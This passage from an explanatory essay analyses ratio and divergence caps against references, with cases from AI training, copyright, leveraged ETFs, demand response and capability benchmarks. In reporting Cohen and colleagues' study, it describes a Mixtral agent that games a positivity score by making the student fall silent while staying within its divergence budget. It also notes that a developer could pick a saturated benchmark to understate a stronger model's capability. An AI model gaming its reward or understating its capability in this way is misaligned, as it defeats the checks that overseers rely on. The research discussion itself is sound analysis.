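With *p* = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000) = 1.09 and the second is −0.09, so they sum to 1 nat. A budget of 1 nat therefore lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to about 9.5%. A ratio cap of 2 would keep it to at most two in a million.

| Limit | Event with a reference risk of one in a million | Event with a reference risk of one in a hundred |
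|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 2 | Two in a million | 2% |
| Divergence budget of 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 8% |
| Divergence budget of 0.69 nats | 6.8% | 28% |
| Divergence budget of 1 nat | 9.5% | 36% |
| Divergence budget of 10 nats | 76% | 100% |

Capping the ratio at 2 is the same as capping the *largest* log-ratio at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the 0.69-nat cap applies only to the average log-ratio, the rare event can become 68,000 times as likely.

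Good average performance at a small divergence from the reference is little reassurance about performance at a larger one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines training language models with scores that are wrong about the best answers. With such scores, results can look acceptable while the divergence is small and then collapse as it grows.

Like a ratio cap, a finite cap on KL divergence rules out any event that is impossible with the reference, because giving that event any probability above zero makes the divergence infinite. A cap on total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any event, doesn't rule such events out. A cap of 0.01 would let any event become one percentage point more likely, including events that the reference never causes.

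### When the reference is an imitation

An infinite penalty for new behaviour is only useful if the reference gives harmful behaviour a probability of exactly zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the references developers use for language models won't do this. People trust the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that humans follow, but the developer only has a model that imitates humans.

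A good imitation gives a reasonable probability to everything the humans do. It may also give a small probability to things they would never do, because no finite record rules them out. In the simplest case, the humans never take a certain action, the imitation takes it with a tiny probability, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitation. The agent's divergence from the imitation is zero and the humans' divergence from the imitation is tiny, but the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite. A ratio cap against the imitation would also allow this, since the agent's ratio to the imitation is 1.

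The main theorem from Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator that predicts using every computable explanation of the human record, with more weight on shorter ones. When something happens for the first time, the record is equally consistent with people carrying on as usual and with people dropping everything to pursue the agent's score. If the event and the score are both simple to describe, the second explanation is only slightly longer than the first, so the imitator must give it some weight. The agent can then switch to near-optimal pursuit of its score while adding only a small, one-off amount to its divergence from the imitator. Collecting more human data barely helps, because there are almost always simple events that haven't happened yet.

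They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned a score for how positive the student's replies sounded. It had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, because silence from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks. Starting the silence used much of the budget early on, and continuing it used little. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. An automated judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

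A budget of 10 nats can turn an event with a probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than its budget allowed it to move from the imitation.

The experiment supports only part of the theory, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody can run the idealized imitator, and the theorem relies on high-scoring behaviour being simple *because* it is optimal, which the silent teacher doesn't demonstrate. The transcripts do support the weaker claim that an agent can find simple behaviour that the imitation hardly ever produces and make it routine while staying within its budget.

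Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human record and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the true explanation is in the set, this reference never overstates how likely the humans are to do something, so a cap against it is at least as strict as a cap against the humans themselves. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. But nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model, and keeping an agent close to human behaviour may also limit how far it can surpass human performance.

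### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the multiplication bound to limit the chance that a model that generates text or images reproduces a protected work from its training data. Under American law, a copyright holder has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar, so two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's rights. The natural reference is therefore a model that never had access to the work.

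For each protected work *C*, let safe*_C_* be a model whose training data did not include it. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2*ᵏ* × safe*_C_*(*y* | *x*)

This is a ratio cap with *c* = 2*ᵏ*, so the chance that *p* produces something similar to *C* is at most 2*ᵏ* times the chance that the safe model does so by accident. For a long text, the safe model's chance is so small that even a large multiple of it is negligible.

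Vyas and colleagues also consider a cap on KL divergence. They get nearly the same bound if the log-ratio stays close to its average, plus an extra term for the probability that it doesn't. In the 1-nat example above, that term would be about 9.5%, which is all of the risk in the example.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so the developer can instead split the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For each possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At least one of the two models was trained without any given protected work, and the combined model can exceed that model's probability for an output only through the rescaling. If the lower probabilities add up to 0.8, the combined model's probability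 is capped at 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that model's. The cap becomes weaker as the two models disagree more.

The safe model's own risk isn't always small. If a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will print it, and the combined model can do the same and still pass the relative limit. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes a protected text into it.

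Aloni Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness can still allow word-for-word copying. One problem is that the cap applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and another model answers the *n*th prompt with the *n*th binary digit of a novel. The novel's digit has a probability of 1 with this model and ½ with the safe one, so the ratio is 2 and the model passes with *k* = 1. A user who asks for all the digits in turn gets the whole novel. With a smaller *k*, the user can still get it but needs more prompts.

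The shortcut can also fail to prevent copying. Suppose the training method stores each book under a description of its ideas and returns the book when a prompt matches the description. The half-model that saw the book is certain to return it, while the other half-model gives it some tiny probability. The lower of the two probabilities is tiny for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the book has a probability of 1. The user has then copied the book with a prompt that contains only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The cap still formally holds, but the two models disagree so completely on this prompt that it allows almost anything.

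These constructions are artificial, and Aloni Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. He also cites an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that reliably got a protected image model to reproduce a chosen work. He considers this good but not conclusive evidence, because they used a different version of the protective algorithm from the original. The legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object to the reference itself. By his account, they argue that people who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. A "safe" model could copy the work from another source if its training data contained an unlabelled copy, an adaptation or long quotations.

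Software developers face a similar problem. They can legally recreate a program in a "clean room", where a team works from a description of what the program does without seeing its code. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) notes that it is harder to prove the team didn't draw on the original code when it uses AI, because the AI may have been trained on that code.

Aloni Cohen compares everything a user does with the model instead of one prompt at a time. Suppose the user would have copied a given work with probability at most *β* when using a model trained without it. Cohen wants to guarantee that the same user's chance of copying anything with the real model is at most some chosen *κ*, and he proves that differential privacy can provide this guarantee. Differentially private training limits how much any one item in the data can change the probability of any result, roughly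 to a factor of *e^ε*. This is another ratio cap, but it covers all of the user's prompts together. The guarantee also requires that no protected work has influenced more than one item in the data.

The guarantee is weak for large datasets because the risk adds up over all *N* protected works:

*κ* ≈ *e^ε* × *N* × *β*

In his illustration, *ε* is 5 and *N* is 200,000, so the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone who would tolerate a 10% chance of copying would then need a *β* of about one in 300 million. (His text gives one in a million, which doesn't follow from the formula.) He conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a *β* of one in a million or one in a billion, but nobody can check this. He also thinks cleaning enough data to train a large model from scratch is hopeless, although cleaning tens of thousands of items might be feasible. So the new definition deals with repeated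 prompts, but the result still depends on a reference risk that nobody has measured.

### What an observer can infer from a pass

Suppose someone learns only that a system passed a ratio test with a cap of 2. Before the test, she thought the system and its reference each had an even chance of being safe (a risk of one in a million) or dangerous (one in a hundred), independently of each other.

| System | Reference | Result |
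|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Passes |
| Safe | Dangerous | Passes |
| Dangerous | Safe | Fails |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Passes |

The system is dangerous in one of the three cases in which it passes, so her probability that it is dangerous should fall from a half to a third. Her probability that the *reference* is dangerous should rise from a half to two-thirds, because a dangerous reference makes passing easier. If she had known that the reference was safe, the pass would have ruled out a dangerous system, but if she had known that it was dangerous, she would have learned nothing, since either kind of system would have passed.

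Now suppose that the two systems share a design, so either both are safe or both are dangerous. The system will pass in either case, and the observer again learns nothing. Shared measurement errors are most likely to cancel when the two systems are similar, so a close resemblance makes the ratio more reliable. But the observer can then infer little about actual risk from the result unless someone has established the reference's risk separately. The observer should be more cautious still if the company chose the reference with the result in mind.

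### Conditions for an informative pass

A pass puts a meaningful ceiling on actual risk if four conditions hold:

- Someone knows the reference's risk, or people have accepted that risk for reasons that don't depend on the comparison.
- The evaluator measures the system and the reference in the same way.
- Both can cause the same kinds of harm.
- Both have the same exposure, meaning that people use them equally often and in similar circumstances.

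A pass supports different conclusions depending on whether the reference's risk is known or merely accepted. If the risk is known, the evaluator can multiply it by the cap and compare the result with an absolute limit. If people have merely accepted the reference, a pass with a cap of 1 shows that the new system is no worse than something they already live with. A pass with a cap of 2 doesn't show even that, because the new system could be up to twice as risky as what people have accepted.

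Measuring a fund and its reference in the same way lets the errors they share cancel. An American fund loses some of this benefit if it uses different VaR methods for itself and its index.

A comparison of total expected harm can hide a new kind of harm. Imagine a reference that kills about 1,000 people a year in separate accidents, and a new system that kills nobody in most years but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is the same, so the new system passes that comparison even with a cap of 1. It would fail an outcome-by-outcome comparison with any cap, because the reference never kills a million people at once.

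Many comparisons measure risk per use, which leaves out how often people use the system. Suppose a reference has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per use and people use it 10,000 times a year. It will cause about one accident a century. A new system with twice the risk per use, used ten million times a year, will cause about 20 accidents a year. That is 2,000 times as many accidents, yet the new system meets a cap of twice the reference's risk per use. A cap on the yearly total would prevent this, but before releasing the system, the developer would have to predict how much people will use it.

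## How can the choice of reference manipulate the result?

Those conditions are harder to meet if the party under test picks the reference. Rules often allow this because the party knows its own system best and no single reference suits everyone. It can then look for a *favourable reference*, one that makes its system pass. It may also be able to change the reference. For example, a factory that is paid to use less electricity than usual can first use more to raise the level it will be compared against.

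### The riskiest permitted reference sets the cap

Suppose a regulator caps a system's risk *x* at *k* times the risk of a reference, and the party under test picks the reference from a permitted set whose members have risks *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ. The system passes if it meets the cap for any one of them, so the rule amounts to

*x* ≤ *k* × max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

A party that wants the loosest possible limit picks the riskiest member as the reference. The rule then works as an absolute cap of *k* times that member's risk, and the other members make no difference.

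The fund that failed in the earlier worked example had a volatility of 50%. Its reference had a volatility of 16%, so its relative VaR was 3.1. Now suppose the permitted set also contains an index of small technology companies with a volatility of 28%. Against that index, the ratio is

50 / 28 = 1.8

and the fund passes without changing anything it owns. Its VaR is still 32.8%. It could even raise its volatility to 56%, for a VaR of 36.7%. The original reference would have stopped it at about 21%.

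The fund may deserve to pass. If it invests in small technology companies, the second index is the right one and 1.8 is a fair measure of its leverage. But if it invests in large companies and picked the index for its volatility, its leverage is actually about 3.1. The ratio is 1.8 in both cases, so a supervisor has to check what the fund owns.

A regulator who expects funds to do this could lower *k*, but that would mostly penalize funds that choose their index honestly. To keep every fund's volatility at or below 32% when the riskiest permitted index has 28%, the regulator would need a *k* of 1.14. A fund that picked the 16% index because it matched its investments could then have a volatility of only 18.3%.

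A fund can get a higher volatility cap by switching references. If two indexes take turns being the more volatile one, a fund that can switch at will always has the higher of the two caps. Blending references doesn't raise the cap further, because the components' movements partly offset each other, so a mixed portfolio with no short positions can't be more volatile than its most volatile component.

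Measurement error also helps the party that chooses the reference. Suppose ten indexes have the same true volatility, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10%. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 15% too high on average. A fund that picks this index effectively raises a cap of 2 to about 2.3, even though all ten indexes are reasonable choices and the fund reports every number correctly.

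### Which reference is favourable?

A risky reference is favourable when the rule caps risk. Other tests reward other choices:

| Test | To pass, the system must | Favourable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cap | be at most *k* times as risky as the reference | A risky one |
| Capability cap | be no more capable than a reference model already judged safe | The most capable model that counts as safe |
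| Claim of improvement | do better than the reference | A weak one, or a dangerous one if the claim is about safety |
| Uplift over people without the model | add little to what people can already do | Skilled people with good tools |

The last row concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Suppose people with the model complete 60% of the steps in a dangerous task, people with only textbooks complete 20%, and people with a search engine and an older AI model complete 50%. The uplift is 40 percentage points over the textbook group but only 10 over the search engine group. A developer that wants to show its model isn't dangerous would prefer the search engine group as the reference, because it makes the uplift smaller. That group may well also be the more realistic reference, since most people do have a search engine.

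A company can gain from comparing the same model with a weak older model in its advertising and with the strongest model it can find when it has to meet a capability cap.

### The dispute over highly leveraged funds

American fund companies tested the limits of this choice in October 2025. A leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF), whose shares trade on a stock exchange, aims for a multiple of an asset's daily return. A "3x" fund on Apple shares should gain 3% on a day when Apple gains 1% and lose 3% when Apple loses 1%. Several companies proposed dozens of 3x funds on single stocks, and a firm called Volatility Shares then proposed funds of up to 5x, as described in The Daily Upside's *Volatility Shares Dares SEC to Approve 5x Leveraged ETFs*.

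These funds can't pass the American VaR test against the assets they track. Let the asset's VaR be *V*. For any given market movement, a 3x fund's positions lose three times as much as the asset. If we ignore fees, the fund's VaR is 3*V* and its relative VaR is

3*V* / *V* = 3

To bring this ratio down to 2, the fund needs a reference with a VaR of at least 3*V* / 2 = 1.5*V*. If the reference and the asset have the same shape of distribution, the reference must be at least 1.5 times as volatile as the asset. A 5x fund needs a reference with a VaR of at least 2.5*V*.

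Nadig (2025), in *5 Things to Know About 5X ETFs*, put the VaR of the S&P 500 at about 8.6% at the time. A 5x fund on that index would have had a VaR of 43%, so it would have needed a reference with a VaR of at least 21.5%, half its own. That is close to the highest VaR SEC staff had found for the S&P 500 since 1957.

The timing of the filings mattered because much of the SEC's staff was on furlough during a government shutdown, and Nadig explained that such filings take effect after 75 days unless the agency stops them. Volatility Shares filed for 27 funds on 14 October, and Structured Retail Products' *Volatility Shares seeks SEC approval for 5x leveraged trackers* gives their effective date as 29 December.

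#### How a fund might have passed

Nadig suspected that the issuers planned to use the option that lets an actively managed fund use its own securities, excluding derivatives, as its reference, though he stressed that he had no direct evidence. At first, this option seems to make the limit harder for a leveraged ETF to meet. He gave the example of an existing 2x corn fund that held only cash and derivatives, so its reference would be cash, which has almost no VaR.

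The fund would therefore have to get the cash out of the reference and leave something volatile in it. Nadig noticed that another issuer, Leverage Shares, had said in a filing that it could treat certain reverse repurchase agreements, a form of borrowing, as derivatives under the rule. He guessed that a fund might reclassify much of its cash this way and keep another leveraged ETF as its only security. He also suggested that a fund might use options with lopsided payoffs.

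Suppose the only security a fund owns is a 2x ETF on the same stock. The reference has a VaR of 2*V*. A 3x fund would have a ratio of 3*V* / 2*V* = 1.5 and pass, however little of the 2x ETF it owned. A 5x fund would have a ratio of 2.5 and still fail. To pass, it would need a reference with at least 2.5x leverage, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that no 3x single-stock ETF existed in the United States. Nadig's guess therefore fits the 3x funds better than the 5x single-stock funds, unless the 5x funds also used options or a more volatile security.

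The issuers' planned references are not public. *SEC Says No to 5x ETFs* (2025) reports only that some issuers hoped to justify a reference other than the asset their funds tracked. The rule's wording may allow this, because it requires a fund that tracks a multiple of an index to use that index as its reference, and a single company's stock is not an index in the ordinary sense.

#### The SEC's response

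On 2 December 2025, the SEC published nearly identical letters to nine issuers, including Direxion, ProShares, Tidal and Volatility Shares. It told them that a fund must use the asset it tracks as its reference, so a 3x Apple fund must use Apple. According to FinanceFeeds' *SEC Slams the Brakes on 3–5x Crypto ETFs, Citing Leverage Limits*, the SEC reasoned that the reference provides the "unleveraged baseline" for identifying a fund's leverage risk. A reference that itself contains leverage can't provide that baseline.

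The SEC also asked the issuers how they selected their references, according to Wealth Professional's *US SEC hits the brakes on wild ETFs while short sellers get*. It would not continue its review until they changed the funds' objectives or withdrew the filings. Chauhan (2025) reports in *ProShares withdraws some highly leveraged ETF plans after SEC review halt* that ProShares withdrew some of its filings within two days.

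Other issuers did not drop their plans. On 2 March 2026, SEC officials held a group call with funds' lawyers and independent trustees (board members from outside the management company) and asked them to tell issuers not to let the filings take effect. Bloomberg's *SEC Is Pushing Back Against New Wave of High-Leverage ETF Plans* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the call, that it lasted a few minutes and the officials took no questions.

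Justin Young, the chief executive of Volatility Shares, answered with two arguments in The Daily Upside's *Why Highly Leveraged ETFs Are Still in Limbo at SEC*. He said that his funds complied with Rule 6c-11, which lets ordinary ETFs launch without individual permission. But a fund that meets the conditions for a launch still has to meet the limit on leverage. He also said that the SEC was protecting a "monopoly", since a few 3x funds from ProShares and Direxion already trade in the United States because they are older than the 2020 rule. That is a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment, but it has no bearing on which reference is right for a new fund.

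On 30 June 2026, the SEC asked for public comments on new kinds of ETF, including those with what the law firm Chapman called "heightened leverage". The agency still seems to be holding to its 2x limit on leverage. *The SEC's Investment Management Chief Said 3x and 5x Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs* (2026), an article from HedgeCo Insights, quotes the official in charge, Brian Daly, as saying in November, "The law says 2x; we are stopping at 2x." According to the article, some issuers still dispute this and want the SEC to apply a different provision for calculating leverage.

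Meanwhile, Volatility Shares had found a way round the VaR test in Rule 18f-4, which doesn't apply to its 3x funds because they come under the Securities Act of 1933, according to The Daily Upside's *SEC Lets Cboe List 3x Products*. On 2 October 2026, the SEC let the Cboe BZX exchange list six of these funds, which track gold, silver, bitcoin, ether, crude oil and natural gas. They still couldn't trade until their registration statements took effect, according to CoinGape's *SEC Approves First 3x Leveraged Bitcoin and Ethereum ETFs in the US*.

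A 3x gold fund has a relative VaR of 3 against gold, so it would fail the SEC's test if the test applied to it. But the SEC's strict position on references limits leverage only in funds that come under the 1940 Act. Adam Gana, a securities lawyer, told The Daily Upside that the average retail investor sees no difference between those funds and funds outside the Act.

### What funds do when they can choose

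The leveraged funds show that issuers were willing to look for a favourable reference, but the SEC stopped them before anyone could see the results. American mutual funds provide better evidence, because they name an index in their prospectus and report their returns next to it. This comparison is a claim of improvement over the index, so the favourable reference is an index with low returns.

Berk Sensoy's *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2009) classified actively managed American stock funds by the size of the companies they invested in and by whether they favoured "value" shares, which are cheap relative to a company's assets or earnings, or "growth" shares. Almost a third of the funds had chosen an index with a different style from their own. For example, a fund that bought shares in small companies might compare itself with the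 S&P 500.

Sensoy also found that funds that beat their stated index attracted more money afterwards, even when he controlled for performance against measures that matched their style better. Investors were in effect rewarding some funds for the difference between two indexes, which doesn't reflect a manager's skill.

A mismatched index doesn't always make a fund look better. In a year when small companies do badly, a small-company fund will look worse against the S&P 500 than against its proper index. The mismatch can still benefit the fund, because it gains more money from investors in good years than it loses in bad ones. Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano found in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998) that investors put a lot of money into the best performers but don't leave poor performers at the same rate.

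Sensoy concluded that the mismatches were consistent with strategic behaviour, but there are innocent explanations. A fund may choose the S&P 500 because investors know it, and a manager's style can drift after the fund has chosen its index. The response from investors shows that funds have an incentive to choose a mismatched index, but an incentive is weaker evidence of strategic behaviour than a record of what funds do when they change their index.

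*Moving the Goalposts?*, by Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi, studies funds that change the indexes in their prospectuses. A fund that adopts a new index can compare its past returns with the new index's past returns. Suppose a fund earned 6% a year over five years while its index earned 8%. If it switches to an index that earned 5%, its record changes from two percentage points a year behind to one point ahead, although its own returns are the same.

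Funds have honest reasons to change index here too. They may change their strategy, merge with another fund or want a cheaper licence. Vanguard gave lower licence fees as a reason when it moved 22 of its index funds to new indexes in 2012. But these reasons shouldn't lead funds to favour indexes with poor past returns. Mullally and Rossi found that funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high ones, which made their own records look better. This was more common among funds with high fees, funds sold through brokers, and funds that had performed poorly and were losing investors. Funds that did it then attracted new money, although they continued to do worse than their peers.

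The direction of the changes is hard to explain as a coincidence. It doesn't prove that any particular fund acted in bad faith, since a fund that honestly changes to a better-matched index will sometimes pick one with lower returns. This evidence also concerns returns rather than risk, and funds must follow stricter rules when they choose a VaR reference, so they may manipulate that choice less often.

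### Altering the reference

A party with no choice of reference may still be able to change it. This is easiest when the reference is the party's own past behaviour, as in a practice called demand response. When electricity is scarce, a grid operator pays customers to use less than they otherwise would. Nobody can observe what a customer would have used, so the operator estimates it from recent consumption. The payment is then

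price × (estimated normal use − actual use)

A customer can increase the payment by using less during the shortage, as the operator intends, or by using more beforehand.

Something like this happened at Camden Yards, a baseball stadium in Baltimore that a company called Enerwise had enrolled in a demand response programme. The stadium turned on its lights when there was no game, so that turning them off would look like a reduction in electricity use. Enerwise settled the case with the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in 2013.

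FERC also brought a case against a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, that normally generated much of its own electricity. According to FERC, the mill ran its generator less and bought more from the grid on the days used to set its estimate. It then went back to normal and collected payments for the apparent reduction. Days on which the mill earned payments didn't count towards a new estimate, so the inflated estimate stayed in place for months. The mill's owner settled as well.

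A little arithmetic shows when this pays. Suppose the operator averages a customer's use over *n* days, and electricity costs *p* per kilowatt-hour. Wasting one extra kilowatt-hour on each of those days costs *np* and raises the estimate by one. If the operator then uses this estimate for *m* shortages and pays *w* for each kilowatt-hour of reduction, the customer gains *mw*. Inflating the estimate is profitable if

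*mw* > *np*

With a five-day average and a price of 10 cents, the waste costs 50 cents. A single shortage that pays 30 cents doesn't cover this, but ten such shortages pay $3. Manipulation is therefore more profitable when the averaging period is short and the estimate stays in use for a long time.

In *Incentive Effects of Paying Demand Response in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Hung-po Chao and Mario DePillis (2013) analyze this incentive for a FERC rule meant to save electricity. The rule required grid operators to pay customers the full market price for reducing their use, just as they pay power stations for generation. Chao and DePillis show that customers gain by inflating their estimated normal use, which can lead them to waste electricity.

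Customers can also profit without manipulating their past consumption. A factory that already plans to close for a week can offer the grid operator a reduction that would have happened anyway. Its past consumption is a poor guide to what it would have used that week.

A fund that uses its own securities as the reference can likewise buy volatile ones so that it is allowed to hold more derivatives. Unlike a fund that picks a different index, it takes on real risk to change the reference, just as the stadium used real electricity.

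### Hiding ability

In other cases, a party wants its past performance to look worse. A factory manager who earns a bonus for beating a production target has a reason to hold back if this year's output determines next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets that go up rarely come down. Martin Weitzman (1980) analyzed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, with planned economies as a leading example.

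Suppose the manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above the target, and planners raise the next target by a fraction *λ* of any excess. One extra unit earns *b* this year but raises next year's target by *λ*. If output then returns to its old path, the later targets are higher by *λ*(1 − *λ*), *λ*(1 − *λ*)² and so on. The manager loses *b* times each of these amounts. With a yearly discount rate of *r*, all the future losses add up to *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*), so the extra unit is really worth

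*b* − *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*) = *b* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*)

If *r* is 10% and *λ* is one half, the manager keeps a sixth of the nominal bonus. A patient manager, with an *r* close to zero, gains almost nothing from extra output. A manager about to retire keeps all of this year's bonus, so has no reason to hold back output.

The stadium benefited from a high reference because the operator rewarded it for using less electricity than the reference, while the manager benefits from a low one because the planners reward output above it. The manager's behaviour is harder to detect because a factory that could have produced more looks the same as one already at its limit, whereas stadium lights on a day without a game show up on the electricity meter.

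### Is disclosure enough?

A simple response would be to let parties choose their references as long as they disclose them. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made the well-known argument that parties can be expected to disclose even without a rule requiring it.

Suppose each fund's relative VaR against the best-matched reference is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The fund knows the number and can prove it at no cost, and investors prefer low numbers. If no fund disclosed its number, investors would assume the average, 3, so funds with a 1 or a 2 would gain by disclosing. Investors would then know that a silent fund has a 3, 4 or 5, which averages 4, so funds with a 3 would disclose too. The average for the rest would be 4.5, so funds with a 4 would also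 disclose. Only funds with a 5 would have no reason to disclose, and investors could infer that any silent fund has a 5. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

A fund that reports only a flattering comparison can mislead investors. They would not be fooled if they inferred that the best-matched reference gave a worse result, but each step of that inference relies on assumptions that can fail.

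Investors have to notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Some participants knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and others had to guess it. The guessers weren't sceptical enough about silence, so participants with bad numbers could profit by withholding them.

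The mutual funds provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. American funds that change their index must explain why to shareholders and, for that year, show their results against both the old index and the new one. Mullally and Rossi still found that money flowed to funds that had improved their records by changing their index. Many investors either didn't read the disclosures or didn't act on them.

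Unravelling can also stop if investors can't tell whether a party has anything to disclose. A fund may be silent because the comparison went badly or because nobody ran it. Investors then can't treat silence as proof of a bad result, so a party that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the comparison. Cost has a similar effect, because even a fairly safe party may decide that the gain in reputation isn't worth the price of a proper comparison.

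The audience also rarely knows how many references a party tried. A fund reports one index and one ratio whether it used the first index it considered or searched through ten. If it searched, the ratio probably benefits from measurement error, as in the example where the cap rose from 2 to 2.3, but readers couldn't tell this from the disclosure.

A pass mark weakens the incentive further. In the unravelling argument, every improvement in the number is worth something, so each party wants to distinguish itself from those slightly worse. Under a cap of 2, funds with ratios of 1.2 and 1.9 have the same legal status. Unless investors care about the difference, the safer fund gains nothing by proving that it used a stricter reference.

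Mandatory disclosure solves some of these problems because the party can no longer stay silent. It works best when outsiders can repeat the comparison themselves. Anyone with price data can calculate the volatility of a public stock index and try a different index. Checking what a factory could have produced or how much electricity a stadium would have used is much harder. Even a fully informed regulator needs the power to reject a reference. The SEC could calculate that a 3x Apple fund fails when measured against Apple without knowing the issuer's intended reference, but it stopped the launch by insisting on Apple as the reference.

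## Can the capabilities of two AI models be compared this way?

Value-at-risk (VaR) has a true zero, so the SEC could say that a 3x Apple fund has three times the risk of Apple shares. Cash has almost no VaR, and a portfolio that can lose twice as much as another has twice the VaR. A rule that let an AI model be at most twice as capable as a reference model would need a measure of capability that also has a true zero, and on which twice the score means twice the capability.

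A cap of "no more capable than the reference" requires only a ranking of the two models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Opus 5, describes that model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, whose risks Anthropic had already assessed. Even an overall ranking depends on how much each task counts if one model is better at some tasks and worse at others.

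### Which measures have a true zero?

The ratio of two temperatures depends on whether they are measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because zero on either scale doesn't mean an absence of heat. For example, 20°C is twice 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, and the ratio is 1.36. The ratio of two lengths is the same in metres and feet, because zero means no length in both units.

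Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. This scale has a zero point, but it stops at 100%. If the reference scores 60%, no model can score more than 1.67 times as high (100/60), so every model would satisfy a cap of twice the reference's score. The same is true for any reference that scores 50% or more.

The ratio also depends on how many easy questions the benchmark contains. Suppose one model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 20, a ratio of 2. If the benchmark's makers add 100 questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 70% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.17 even though neither model has changed.

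A test can't even rank two models once both score close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge. A developer could use such a test to claim that a much stronger model was no more capable than its reference.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also combines many benchmarks into a single index. The index has no ceiling, but its zero is arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, a ratio of 1.29. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the scores would be 26.2 and 62.5, and the ratio would be 2.39.

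The difference is 36.3 points in both cases, so a rule could cap the difference. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI also says that when the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, another measure of capability. At that time, capping the difference at 5 points would have been roughly equivalent to capping the ratio of time horizons at 2, but the two measures may not keep moving together.

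Money is another measure with a true zero. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, list the limits that companies set in their safety policies. One limit, set by the AI company Magic, is reached when a model makes certain cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. This ratio is meaningful and has no ceiling, but somebody has to estimate what the attacks would cost with and without the model.

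### Task length in human hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes 50% of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Zero hours means no task at all, so it makes sense to say that one model's time horizon is twice another's.

To estimate a horizon, METR has the model try about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, usually eight times each. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the chance of success is

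P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*^β*)

where *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

If METR had overestimated all the human times by the same factor, the error would cancel in the ratio of two horizons. The ratio does depend on the success rate, though. The length of task a model completes 80% of the time is

*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

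In an invented example, the new model has an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, and the reference has an *h* of 6 hours and a *β* of 1. At a 50% success rate, the new model's horizon is twice the reference's. At 80%, its horizon is 1.2 hours and the reference's is 1.5, so the ratio is 0.8. A rule that used time horizons would therefore have to state the success rate as well as the cap.

A model with twice the time horizon also isn't necessarily twice as useful or twice as dangerous. METR (2026) explained in a January post that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work a model can automate, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, so a ratio of software horizons may be a poor guide to other abilities.

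### How a scoring choice changes the verdict

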